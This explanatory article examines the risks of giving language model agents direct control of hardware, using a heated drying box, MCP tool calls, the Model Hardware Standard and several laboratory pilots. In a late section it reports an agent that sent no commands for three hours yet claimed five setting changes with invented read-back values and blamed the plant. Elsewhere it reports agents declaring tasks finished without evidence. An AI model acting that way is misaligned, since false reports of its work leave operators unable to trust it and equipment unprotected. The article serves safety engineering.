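# Risks of giving general-purpose language model agents direct control of hardware interfaces

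## How a chat message reaches a relay

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text and cannot operate devices on their own. Over the past few years, developers have built software that treats certain pieces of that text as requests and carries them out, for instance by searching a database or editing a file. The same software can operate a switch, read a thermometer or drive a laboratory robot, and hobbyists, research laboratories and some manufacturers now use general-purpose models this way. How safe this is depends a good deal on what lies between the model and the device.

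### Agents and tool calls

A language model agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches a goal. Each action is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The model only writes the request, and the surrounding software, called the harness, executes it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats agency as a property of the whole arrangement, which includes the model, the harness, the environment where actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task. In practice, a weak model with very broad permissions may be able to do things that a strong model without any cannot.

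*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop for robots in about twenty lines of code. At each turn, the harness gathers instructions, tool descriptions and fresh sensor data for the model to read. The model picks an action, and the harness executes the call and appends the result to the record. A response that contains no tool call ends the task. Coding agents run the same loop, but the robot version allows only one call per turn because physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict.

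Most tools reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that software uses to offer tools to language models. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, Forlini (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares MCP to USB. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that a year after MCP's release in 2024, developers were downloading its software development kits more than 97 million times a month. In MCP, the program that offers tools is called the server, and the part of the harness that talks to it is called the client.

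### The hardware at the other end

A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, which a chip then turns into a number. An actuator is any part that changes the physical world on command, such as a heater, motor, valve or lock. Most actuators need far more power than a chip can supply. A relay is a switch that lets a small electrical signal turn these larger loads on and off. The signal comes from an output pin, a metal contact on a chip that software can set to one of two voltages, high or low. Pins of this kind can do little beyond the operations listed in F Prime's *Hardware Driver Functionality*, part of the documentation of a NASA software framework: reading, writing and interrupts (alerts that an input has changed).

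The chip with the pins is usually a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer that reads sensors and drives outputs. Factories tend instead to use a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads every input, runs a fixed control program, and sets every output.

Now take an invented example, a small enclosure of the sort people use to dry plastic filament. Inside is a 500 W electric heater, which a relay switches. Warming the box and its contents by one degree takes 20 kJ. The box loses 5 W for every degree by which it is warmer than the room, the room is at 20 °C, and the contents suffer damage above 60 °C. If $T$ is the temperature in the box and $P$ the heater's power in watts, then

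$$20{,}000\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - 5\,(T - 20).$$

With the relay closed the box at first warms by 1.5 degrees a minute. It passes 30 °C after about 7 minutes and 60 °C after about 34, and if nobody opens the relay it levels off at 120 °C. Holding it at 30 °C takes only 50 W on average, so the heater should be on for a tenth of the time. (An oversized heater is perfectly normal. One of exactly 50 W would take hours to get there.)

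### "Warm the box to 30 degrees"

Suppose a microcontroller drives the relay from pin 5 and reads a temperature sensor in the box, and the owner types this request into a chat window.

Before the model reads the chat message, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, which is how clients discover tools in the Model Context Protocol. The harness adds the server's reply to the text the model reads. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), each entry in the reply has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the expected parameters. In this example there are two entries, `read_temperature` and `set_pin`. Unless somebody adds a camera picture or a wiring diagram, the model has no other information about the hardware.

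The model reads the temperature, gets 20 °C, and chooses to switch on pin 5. The client wraps that choice in a message to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_pin",
    "arguments": { "pin": 5, "level": "high" }
  }
}
```

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake between client and server, so each request now also includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The revision also removed protocol-level sessions, so a server on the network can no longer use the end of a session as a cue to switch the heater off.

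The server's next step depends on the product. Golioth's *tinymcp* is a published example that covers the whole path from chat message to pin. Golioth sells cloud services for connected devices, and its MCP server translates the client's message into a remote procedure call and sends it through the company's cloud to the microcontroller. A three-statement function on the microcontroller then sets the pin, writes a line to a log and returns OK. In the demonstration the pin lights an LED, but the same function would close a relay.

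Some of the demonstration's shortcuts are harmless with an LED but would matter with a heater. The function returns OK without measuring anything, so the reply shows only that the function ran. The firmware also sets the pin to its active state at start-up, before it has a network connection, so the light comes on whenever the board restarts. Golioth labels the project experimental and urges "extreme caution" in giving AI systems physical capabilities.

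The OK travels back along the same path into the model's text. Wang and colleagues see a basic difference from programming here. A command on a computer finishes with an exit code, a number that reports success or failure, whereas a gripper that has closed may hold a cup or only air. They also worked out what a reliable check is worth. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the check on it is right with probability $\alpha$, and the agent may try up to $k$ times, the chance of a true success is

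$$p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

where $r$ is the chance that the check triggers another try. Take a step that works 85% of the time and allow five attempts. With a perfect check the formula gives 99.99%. With a check no better than a coin toss it gives 82%, worse than trying once and leaving it alone. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed one does no harm, and the second assumption is a generous one for a heater.

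The model checks the box by calling `read_temperature` again. After about seven minutes, a reading near 30 °C should lead it to set pin 5 low, but nothing in the loop guarantees that it will. The task ends when the model writes a response without a tool call, and if that response only says that the box is warming up, the relay stays closed.

### Generic and device-specific tools

`set_pin` is a generic tool. It works with anything that anyone connects to the board, which is why it is popular and why it leaves so much out. A device-specific tool for the same box might have this definition:

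```json
{
  "name": "set_temperature",
  "description": "Target for the drying box. A thermostat on the device holds it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "celsius": { "type": "number", "minimum": 20, "maximum": 45 }
    },
    "required": ["celsius"]
  }
}
```

The call "set pin 5 high" does not show that the pin controls a heater, or that the heater is ten times stronger than the job requires. It has no unit, range or duration. It does not even specify whether high means on, since many relay boards switch on when the pin goes low. The missing information affects the software as much as the model. Zhu and Cai point out that a typed call lets the receiving service check the arguments against a schema, identify the caller and record the request. A server that applies the schema above will reject 300 °C, whatever led the model to request it. No comparable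 check is possible for pin 5, because "high" is a valid value whether the box is at 20 °C or 59 °C.

Operating-system developers know this problem. Microsoft's *Windows drivers security best practices for driver developers* lists the ability to read and write input and output ports as an example of dangerous driver behaviour. Golioth's demonstration falls somewhere in between. Its tool names, `light_on` and `light_off`, indicate what the tools do, but the published tool list contains only those names, without descriptions or limits, and the names would stay the same if somebody moved the wire to a different load.

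Writing a specific tool for every part takes work, some of which can be automated. *DS2Agent* (2026) presents a system that builds a device's description, a model of its behaviour and its driver code from the manufacturer's datasheet, then offers the result to agents through MCP. Its evaluation covers ten devices in seven categories. Where a physical device is present, the system can compare measurements with predictions and refine the calibration for that unit, while the datasheet remains the reference. This helps with components but not with whatever is connected to them. A relay's datasheet gives the coil voltage and the maximum current, but it contains nothing about the 500 W heater that the relay switches.

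A range in a schema constrains the number in a request but doesn't account for the state of the hardware. Zhu and Cai list what else physical commands need, including calibration data, the age and uncertainty of each sensor value, a declaration of whether a command is safe to repeat, and an emergency stop that does not depend on the model.

### Three ways to divide the work

With `set_pin`, the agent acts as the thermostat. It reads the temperature, decides, switches the relay, waits and reads again, and every step passes through the model. This takes almost no preparation and lets the agent respond to events nobody planned for, but the model, the harness and the network must all be working when the relay should open.

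With `set_temperature`, the agent chooses a target and an ordinary controller switches the relay to maintain it. A few lines of firmware can do this by closing the relay below 29.5 °C and opening it above 30.5 °C. The chip can run that check every second for years, whether or not the chat is still open. *Physical AI* (2026) describes larger systems that work the same way, in which devices coordinate through shared interfaces but each keeps its own feedback and its own interlocks (safeguards that physically or electrically prevent a dangerous action whatever the controller commands). An agent can also adjust the controller itself. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* describes how Claude did this with twelve settings of a laser controller at the quantum computing company QuEra. Adjusting the controller brings back some of the risk, since a badly tuned controller can overshoot a sensible target.

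The agent can also write a program that runs without it. Anthropic watched Claude nudge a laser, check the effect through a camera and repeat this until it could write a script that aligned the beam in a single command, with no model involved. noze finds the same pattern across the published pilots and considers it their most solid part, because people can read such a script and track its versions. That seems right, since a reviewer can test a script before it runs, but not a decision that a model has yet to make. However, the script also repeats any mistake in the agent's understanding. "Heater on for seven minutes, then off" takes the box from 20 °C to 30 °C as intended, but if the box starts at 55 °C, the same script leaves it above 61 °C.

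### The Model Hardware Standard

All three arrangements are possible under the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Anthropic's specification for drivers that let agents operate physical devices. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, calls MHS a hardware counterpart to MCP. The article quotes the Janelia scientist Arco Bast as saying that making a camera and a microscope stage work together used to require custom software, and that a complicated experiment could take weeks of such work. Anthropic says this work now takes hours or minutes.

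The central piece is a standardised driver, software that translates between a computer's operating system and a device. It reduces every device to a few basic operations. "Read" gets a quantity, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one, such as the target temperature. The driver also announces the device in a standard format, so agents and devices can find each other over a network.

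The part intended for language models consists of tags, in which the owner describes in natural language what may not be clear from the code alone, such as the weight of a robot arm, in Anthropic's example. Owners can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that covers what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Older standards such as SiLA 2 in laboratories and OPC UA in industry already connect instruments. In noze's reading, MHS is new because it provides a device description that is meant for a model to read and includes the physical limits.

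An agent that has read the file can control the device through MCP, the command line or code files. Code files are for long tasks and for operations too fast for the model to reason through, because they chain driver commands that the devices then carry out on their own.

The owner of the heated box might write that its contents deform above 60 °C. The protection then depends on how accurate and complete that description is, since a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee complete tags, as Zhu and Cai observe. Anthropic's announcement also leaves open how a sentence becomes an enforced limit and what the limit applies to. A cap on the target temperature would stop an agent from requesting 80 °C, but it would not protect against a relay whose contacts have stuck together. That would require a cap on the measured temperature and a second way to cut the power.

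MBF Bioscience is building an MHS driver for its microscope software, ScanImage. The company says that devices declare bounds, interlocks and emergency stops within the standard, and that agents operate within these limits by default. Its driver validates a whole configuration before arming the microscope, allows an agent to change only a short list of settings during a run, and lets an emergency stop bypass the queue of pending commands. The company is still testing the driver and has not shipped it.

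Outsiders cannot yet check any of this against the text of the standard. At the end of August, noze found no public specification, licence, conformance tests or written security model. On 22 September, Sigfox South Africa (2026), a network operator exploring the standard, still described MHS as being in a limited research preview. Anthropic has promised to open-source MHS together with findings from the preview, but does not appear to have published the specification as of early December 2026.

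### What changes from conventional automation

People have long controlled equipment remotely and used software to switch heaters. Golioth's server can even expose the functions of existing devices without changing their firmware. The source of the command is new. In conventional automation, a designer foresees every command. The engineer who programs a PLC lists the situations the machine can be in, sets the outputs for each, and tests them before anyone starts the machine. The program may contain mistakes, but it is finite and doesn't change from day to day.

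An agent's designer supplies tools, and the model combines them while the equipment is running. Wang and colleagues consider this a strength because the agent can produce complex behaviour without anyone having to script it. It also lets one agent run equipment as different as a microscope and a drying box. However, a safety reviewer has no list of the commands the agent might send. A board with eight output pins has 256 combinations of on and off. A conventional program might use a dozen of them, each chosen deliberately, but `set_pin` lets the model use all 256, in any order and for any length of time.

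## How an agent comes to send the wrong command

Some of the commands an agent can send are hazardous, meaning that they can lead to harm in the current physical state even if they are well formed and within range. An agent can send one even when no attacker has misled it. It may pick the wrong device or the wrong unit, overlook the equipment's state, misread a fault, or treat an earlier command as successful when it failed.

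### The wrong pin or device

The simplest mistake is a wrong number. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, the pin in position 5 of the connector is GPIO 3 in software, while GPIO 5 is in position 29. If the owner of the drying box counts positions on the board but `set_pin` takes GPIO numbers, the command will switch some other load, or nothing. Both numbers are valid, so the agent gets an OK instead of an error, and the temperature it reads stays at 20 °C.

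A careful agent might then switch on each pin for half a minute and watch the thermometer. In that time the heater delivers 15 kJ, which warms the box by 0.75 degrees, enough for an ordinary sensor to detect. This would identify the heater, but it would also briefly run whatever else is on the board, which might be a pump or a door lock.

Another approach takes the choice of device away from the model. Tetsuwan Scientific, one of the laboratories that tried the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), writes protocols that specify an operation but not a machine. According to noze, a protocol can call for five minutes at 15,000 rpm, and Tetsuwan's software then searches the network for a suitable centrifuge and converts the value into that machine's parameters. People can test this lookup in advance, but it still relies on somebody having described each machine correctly.

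An agent can also choose the right device when the wrong object is in it. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, observes that a protocol rarely fails when repeated under ideal conditions, and that the likely causes of failure are loading mistakes and changes in run order. If somebody leaves a plate in the wrong slot, a correct command sends the robot arm to the correct coordinates, where it picks up the wrong samples. Automata reports that in a demonstration of its own product, the platform, not Claude, detected misplaced labware. The platform then called Claude through MHS to diagnose the problem and propose a recovery, which the platform assessed.

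### The wrong unit

An American owner who types "set the box to 72" probably means 72 °F, or 22 °C. If the tool has a parameter called `target` with no unit, the model may send 72 unconverted and the firmware may treat it as Celsius. After about 49 minutes of continuous heating, the box reaches 72 °C, well above the temperature that damages its contents.

The `set_temperature` tool described earlier would reject this request because its maximum is 45 °C. The limit works here because the two readings of the number are so far apart, which isn't always the case. Suppose a tool closes the relay for a given time, and the model sends 420, in seconds, to firmware that counts minutes. Seven hours is an ordinary time for drying filament, so no sensible limit on duration would stop the command. Without a thermostat, the box would reach nearly 120 °C.

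The same confusion can affect how the agent interprets sensor readings. A sensor that reports in Fahrenheit returns 68 for a box at room temperature. An agent that assumes Celsius will treat the box as far too hot and never switch on the heater.

A speed given in the correct unit may still produce the wrong force, because the force on a sample in a centrifuge depends on the rotor's radius as well as its speed. At 15,000 rpm, a sample 8 cm from the axis experiences about 20,000 times the force of gravity, and one 10 cm from the axis about 25,000 times. A protocol used on different centrifuges should therefore specify the force.

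Language models can reliably convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, but errors arise when a number is given without its unit. The easiest remedy is to include the unit in the parameter's name and in the sensor's reply.

### A valid value in the wrong state

Suppose the owner replaces the filament with wax parts that soften at 40 °C. A request for 45 °C is now hazardous, even though the device and unit are correct and the value is within the range. The server has no field for the contents of the box, so the model will not learn of the change unless the owner mentions it.

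Sometimes the agent acts on information that was correct earlier but is now out of date. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. The agent opens the cabinet and confirms that it is open, but the door then swings shut. The next step of the plan is still to put the object inside, and the command for it is still well formed. The harness that Wang and colleagues built for robots partly addresses this by replacing the camera images and distance readings before every decision, but a change between the reading and the movement can still make the command wrong.

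Equipment limits don't prevent every kind of damage either. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that an agent can keep every machine within its operating range and still use up an irreplaceable sample. The essay adds that a command labelled "read" can do harm, since some measurements consume material or expose a specimen. Software developers normally let an agent read without restriction, but on a microscope whose laser bleaches the sample, this could ruin an experiment.

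### The wrong diagnosis: Genentech's foaming well

The best-known example of a misread physical fault comes from the biotechnology company Genentech, which tested MHS on the BCA assay, a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample. A reagent changes colour according to the amount of protein, and a plate reader measures the colour. The test also used a robotic arm and a liquid handler, a machine that draws up and dispenses small volumes through disposable tips.

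Genentech asked Claude to find the best pipetting speed for two liquids, water and a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin. Claude had to match its transfers as closely as possible to one an expert had made on the same plate. In noze's account, it settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, with root-mean-square errors of 0.016 and 0.181. Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable for the equipment. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a tip or detect fluid.

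Viscous solutions foam easily, and the bubbles change the volume that the pipette tip draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different parameters, which agitated the liquid and produced more bubbles. Anthropic reports that Claude mistook these errors for software bugs and that the researchers had to guide it to recognise them as physical failures.

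The researchers explained that bubbles had caused the error and told Claude to move to a clean well and use fewer mixing cycles. Claude did this for the rest of the run. The lesson was then added to reusable skills, written instructions that an agent can load when needed.

Retrying is a sensible habit in software, where a failed request often leaves nothing behind and the second attempt starts from the same place as the first. In the well, each attempt changed the liquid. The formula for retries given earlier assumes that this doesn't happen, and a small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the first attempt has an even chance of working, and each further attempt in the same well has half the chance of the one before. Five attempts then succeed about 70% of the time. If each attempt started in a clean well, with an even chance every time, the figure would be 97%. (These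 numbers are invented. Genentech's well may have been better or worse.)

The saved instructions should prevent a repeat of this mistake, but the agent still can't see the well. If a blocked tip or an empty well produced the same error message, an agent following the instructions would move to a clean well, mix more gently and fail again, using up more sample each time.

QuEra, a quantum computing company, ran into a similar limit with Claude. The model could improve the software that controlled a laser, but noze reports that it could not diagnose hardware faults because it understood the equipment only through its programs.

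People, too, can underestimate a source of error. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses to improve its model of pipetting precision and found that roughly a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The staff knew about the effect but had not expected it to be so large. An agent adjusting pipetting speeds based on the uncorrected data would have been trying to compensate for evaporation.

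### Acknowledgement and effect

An acknowledgement is a message that some part of the chain has received a command or carried it out. An effect is the physical change the command was supposed to cause. There may be several points of failure between the two, and the signals available for the heated box differ in how much they confirm.

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
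| The server returns OK | The function ran | Wrong pin, or no power to the relay |
| The relay board reports "on" | The board has set its output | Worn contacts, broken wire, dead heater |
| The heater draws about 2.2 A (at 230 V) | The heater is producing heat | Open door, or too much heat for the contents |
| The measured temperature rises | The air around the sensor is warming | Sensor too close to the heater, contents still cold |

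If the heater is dead, the first two signals still look normal. An agent that relies on them will tell the owner that the box is warming while the filament stays damp. In a longer task, an undetected failure also affects later steps. If a laboratory agent fails to add a reagent and doesn't detect the failure, it will incubate and measure the sample as usual, and may then report a meaningless result.

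The opposite error begins with a timeout. The server closes the relay, but its reply is lost on the network and the client stops waiting. The agent then receives a failure message for an action that succeeded, and the obvious response is to retry. Retrying `set_pin` is harmless because the command is idempotent, meaning that setting a pin high twice has the same effect as setting it once. "Toggle the relay" and "run the heater for seven minutes" are not idempotent. A second toggle would switch the heater off. One seven-minute run heats the box from 20 °C to 30 °C, a second straight afterwards heats it to 39 °C, and five in a row heat it past 60 °C.

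What the agent should do next depends on why it lacks confirmation. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the cabinet. If the agent tried to open the door and a reliable reading shows that it is still shut, trying again is reasonable. If the robot has put the object inside but the evidence is missing, the agent should look first, since the object may already be there. If the door was open and has since closed, the agent should open it again, even though the first command worked. An agent that treats all of these cases as "the step failed" will sometimes repeat work it has already done.

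Wang and colleagues don't leave the decision to check with the model. Their harness runs an evaluator after every manipulation, whether or not the model asks for one. The evaluator's accuracy then limits what retries can achieve. With unlimited attempts, the formula given earlier approaches

$$\frac{p}{(2p-1) + (1-p)/\alpha},$$

where $p$ and $\alpha$ have the same meanings as before. For a step that works 85% of the time and a check that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 98%. In the other 2% of cases the step has failed and the agent believes that it succeeded. More retries cannot reduce that share, because the agent sees no reason to retry.

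A good check can make failures much less dangerous. Claude wrote a script to restore a laser to its correct frequency, and QuEra tested it with no model involved. The script succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the same equipment condition caused all five failures, and that the script did not report success in any of them. A person or another program could therefore act on the failure.

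### What tests have measured

Li and colleagues tested agents in simulated process control, household tasks and robotic manipulation, using several language models. They built a software layer that checks device commands and their effects, and compared it with a baseline that sends the agent's calls straight to the devices. Across five agent frameworks, the baseline made fifty calls to devices or services that were unavailable. In the experiments with different models, the researchers also counted false completions, in which an agent declares a task finished without adequate evidence. The added layer consistently reduced these, and the problem evidently isn't limited to one model. The fifty calls don't show how often such errors happen in everyday use, because the researchers set up the conditions in which those devices were missing.

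Carnegie Mellon University ran a smaller test on real equipment as part of the MHS preview. The researchers created six faults in a system with a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an activated emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. noze calls this the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the pilots.

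Six out of six is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the faults were a random selection of those that occur in practice, a system that misses 39% of such faults would still catch all six about one time in twenty. The selection was not random, and a camera or a status signal can reveal all six faults. Foam in a well, a dead heater behind a working relay and a number in the wrong unit are harder to detect, because the equipment may report that everything is normal.

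General tests of agents mostly measure whether a model can complete a task, which is only part of what matters for hardware. Zhu and Cai report that in the original WebArena study, which tested agents on realistic websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of tasks, while people completed 78%. Later systems have improved substantially. But the review also discusses τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, where systems that could sometimes complete a task were much less able to do so every time.

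Hardware often has to work every time. If an agent runs the drying box once a day and makes a serious mistake in one run out of a thousand, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 31%. A popular measure of progress, the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, gives an owner very little information about errors this rare.

### Would a better model avoid these errors?

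A better model would avoid some of these errors. It is more likely to guess that 72 means Fahrenheit, to notice that two pin-numbering schemes are in use, or to ask what is in the box. It should also improve on Genentech's result. Albumin solutions foam when agitated, which is ordinary laboratory knowledge, and Claude applied this explanation successfully once it was given. Claude had failed to connect an error message with a physical cause, and further training could plausibly help with that. Anthropic says that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

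Zhu and Cai accept that stronger reasoning can help an agent choose actions, fill in arguments and recognise incomplete observations, but they point out that it does not determine how accurate an observation is or whether an action had the right effect outside the model. They also distinguish between a model's competence, the range of actions its tools allow, and the assurance that somebody can verify and contain what it does. In the systems they reviewed, evidence of competence and range was often more direct than evidence of assurance. An owner who connects more devices because the model has improved may end up with more undetected errors than before.

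Some errors are unavoidable for any model that has only the existing sensors. Suppose the temperature sensor has come loose and hangs outside the drying box. The agent switches on the heater, gets an OK, and ten minutes later still reads 20 °C. A dead heater would produce the same messages, but the box would be cold and safe. With the loose sensor, the box is already at 34 °C and on its way to 120 °C. The agent can't work out from the readings which fault it is dealing with. Switching the heater off and on again doesn't help, because the reading stays at 20 °C either way. A current sensor would immediately distinguish the two faults, because it would show 2.2 A if the heater were working and nothing if it were dead.

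Better reasoning can still prevent the damage here, even though it cannot identify the fault. A strong model can work out that both explanations are possible and that opening the relay is safe under either, then switch off the heater and ask the owner to look. A weaker model might decide that the heater is slow and leave it on.

This kind of caution can cause long delays. At QuEra, Claude often stopped to wait for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. The team preferred that to an agent with too little caution. The delay hardly matters for damp filament, but if the box were an incubator full of living cells, switching off the heater and waiting until morning could kill them. The agent would need to know the real temperature before it could choose a safe action.

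## When the agent is slower than the hardware

Between tool calls, equipment continues whatever the last command started. An agent that waits all night for an answer is an extreme case. How much can go wrong between calls depends on how quickly the hardware's state changes and how often the agent acts.

### From microseconds to minutes

The table below compares an agent's pace with that of common hardware. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers controllers for particle accelerators, gives the fastest figure. In *Device Context Protocol*, Yang (2026) timed commands to an ESP32-S3, a cheap and popular microcontroller, and quotes a response time for IoT-MCP, an earlier system that connects language models to sensors. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) gives the model response time, which applies to models with 30 to 70 billion parameters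 on a single high-end graphics chip. According to noze, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 hours while tuning QuEra's laser, or one every 2.6 minutes including the measurements.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A particle detector's first trigger decides which data to keep | microseconds |
| A PLC completes one scan | typically a few milliseconds to a few tens |
| A command reaches an ESP32-S3 and the reply returns | 15.6 ms (median) |
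| A device replies through IoT-MCP | about 205 ms |
| A language model responds once | 200 ms to several seconds |
| Claude completes one laser-tuning experiment | about 2.6 minutes |
| The drying box warms from 30 °C to 60 °C with the relay closed | 27 minutes |

Most of an agent's delay comes from the model. Yang's software checks the permissions, type and range of every command, yet its median round-trip time was within 5 microseconds of that of a simpler protocol without those checks.

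The latency that matters for control is the age of the agent's information when it acts. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests how well frontier agents control robots directly, measures latency this way, from the end of the last observation to the start of the next action. This includes the time taken by any read-only tool calls in between.

*Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) measures how delayed decisions affect a simulated robot. The baseline model picks the next phase of a task from a fixed list in a single pass. The robot completed about 88% of tasks when decisions took up to five times as long as the baseline, but only 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty times, because the scene had changed before the decision arrived. A model that writes its answer piece by piece, as chat models do, is ten to twenty times slower than the baseline.

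### The drying box between two decisions

The drying box is slow by these standards. With the relay closed it tends towards 120 °C. Its heat capacity of 20,000 J per degree, divided by its loss of 5 W per degree, gives a time constant of 4,000 s, which is how long the box takes to cover about 63% of the remaining distance. From a starting temperature $T_0$,

$$T(t) = 120 - (120 - T_0)\,e^{-t/4000},$$

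so the box reaches 60 °C after

$$t = 4000\,\ln\frac{120 - T_0}{60}.$$

If the box is at 30 °C when the agent stops monitoring it, this gives 4,000 × ln(90/60) ≈ 1,622 s, or 27 minutes. The margin shrinks quickly at higher starting temperatures.

| Temperature when the agent last acts | Time until 60 °C |
|---|---|
| 20 °C | 34 minutes |
| 30 °C | 27 minutes |
| 45 °C | 15 minutes |
| 55 °C | 5 minutes |

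An agent that decides every ten seconds would make a good thermostat, since at 30 °C the box warms by only 0.2 degrees in that time. If the agent wakes every ten minutes, the box can climb from 30 °C to 42.5 °C before the relay opens, and it then needs 54 minutes to cool back down. The filament survives, but nobody would call that temperature control. An agent that wakes every half hour finds the box at 62.6 °C, when the damage is done. (Waking a model on a timer is a familiar arrangement among hobbyists, one of whom has Claude tending a tomato plant.)

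A real box would leave even less time, because the heating element stays hot for a while after the relay opens and the air next to it is hotter than the average the equation describes.

### When the agent stops

The agent might not make another decision at all. It can stop in the middle of a task because the network fails, the account reaches its usage limit, the harness crashes, or the person who has to approve the next step is asleep.

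Stopping a software task halfway usually does little harm. Anthropic advises people who run Claude on long scientific coding tasks to have it save its work after every meaningful step, in case the computing allocation runs out mid-session. The saved files stay unchanged until the next session. An output pin also keeps its last value until software changes it or the chip resets or loses power. If the agent closes the relay at 30 °C and then reaches its usage limit, the microcontroller keeps the relay closed, and 27 minutes later the box passes 60 °C.

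Restarting a crashed agent helps only if it happens soon enough. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system in which language models write small agents for networked devices and a supervisor restarts those that crash. After repeated crashes, the supervisor waits minutes, and eventually up to an hour, before trying again, because the outage that caused the crashes will usually end. That delay is reasonable for an agent that collects data, but if the drying box's agent crashes with the relay closed, an hour's wait lets the box heat from 30 °C to 83 °C.

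A lost connection also raises the earlier problem of a command that may or may not have taken effect. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an agent run a sputtering system, which deposits thin films in a vacuum. When the connection returns, their software repeats only read commands, and the agent has to check the machine's state before it can continue or correct anything.

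*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an automated laboratory in which a session that times out while waiting for approval applies no changes and returns the robot to its previous phase. That is the right outcome for a request to switch a heater on. But if the heater is already on and the agent asks to switch it off, a timeout leaves it on. An agent should therefore be free to switch a heater off without permission, and should do so before it asks a question that could take hours to answer.

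An agent can also keep running without controlling anything. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which an agent adjusted the temperature and humidity settings of an industrial air-conditioning plant. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setting had not changed, and both times it attributed this to the plant. To an observer, such an agent appears to be working because it still produces messages on schedule.

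### Watchdogs and maximum on-times

The usual protection is to make the hardware return to a safe state without being told. A safe state is the condition a machine should fall into when something fails. For the drying box it is an open relay. Other equipment needs something else. At the University of Washington, when a researcher tells an agent to stop a DNA-copying reaction, the agent moves the instrument to a 4 °C hold, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

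A watchdog is a timer that forces the safe state unless the controller keeps resetting it. The drying box's firmware could open the relay whenever five minutes pass without a message from the agent. If the agent stops sending messages when the box is at 30 °C, the box reaches only 36.5 °C. Even from 55 °C, it gets no hotter than 59.7 °C, so five minutes is about the longest sensible setting.

The timer has to run on the microcontroller, since a timer in the harness would stop if the harness crashed. The microcontroller may also hang, so most have a second watchdog in hardware that restarts the chip. A restart is only safe if the relay is open at start-up. Golioth's demonstration firmware sets its pin to the active state whenever the board starts, so each restart would turn the heater on.

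If the harness automatically resets the watchdog timer every minute, the watchdog only detects whether the harness has stopped. It would never have expired during those three hours at the air-conditioning plant. A better design requires the agent to decide on each period of heating. For example, a `heat_for` tool that accepts at most five minutes could replace `set_pin`. When the time is up, the relay opens, and the agent must call the tool again to continue heating.

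An agent that is running but mistaken can keep asking, however. A maximum on-time covers this case by limiting how long the relay may stay closed, whatever messages arrive. It has to apply across commands, because several permitted runs in a row can still overheat the box. Suppose that the firmware allows no more than six minutes of heating in any twenty. The highest temperature an agent can then reach, by using its full allowance at the worst moments, is

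$$20 + 100\,\frac{1-e^{-360/4000}}{1-e^{-1200/4000}} \approx 53\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

This rule needs only a clock, so it would still work if the temperature sensor had come loose and were hanging outside the box. However, warming the box from 20 °C to 30 °C takes 22 minutes instead of 7. If the relay's contacts have stuck together, neither timer can stop the heating, and only a separate device such as a thermal cut-off can.

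Some machines take time to become safe after an abort. Aborting a run on Penkov's sputtering system starts a shutdown of about 30 seconds, and the abort command returns long before the shutdown finishes. If the recipe has opened a dialog box for the operator, the shutdown can stall until someone dismisses the box. An agent that starts something else as soon as the command returns may be acting on a machine that is still live.

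A person should also be alerted when the agent stops running. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a camera that photographs fruit flies in an incubator, with an agent running on the camera's own small computer. The computer sends regular signals to a separate service, which messages the researcher's phone if they stop. The researchers added this alert after losing 51 hours of images. At the time, the camera program depended on a live video service, so stopping that service during unrelated work also stopped the recording, and nobody noticed for two days. An alert like this suits a camera, where a gap loses data. With a heater, the relay has to open first, because someone may not be able to see the message and get home within 27 minutes.

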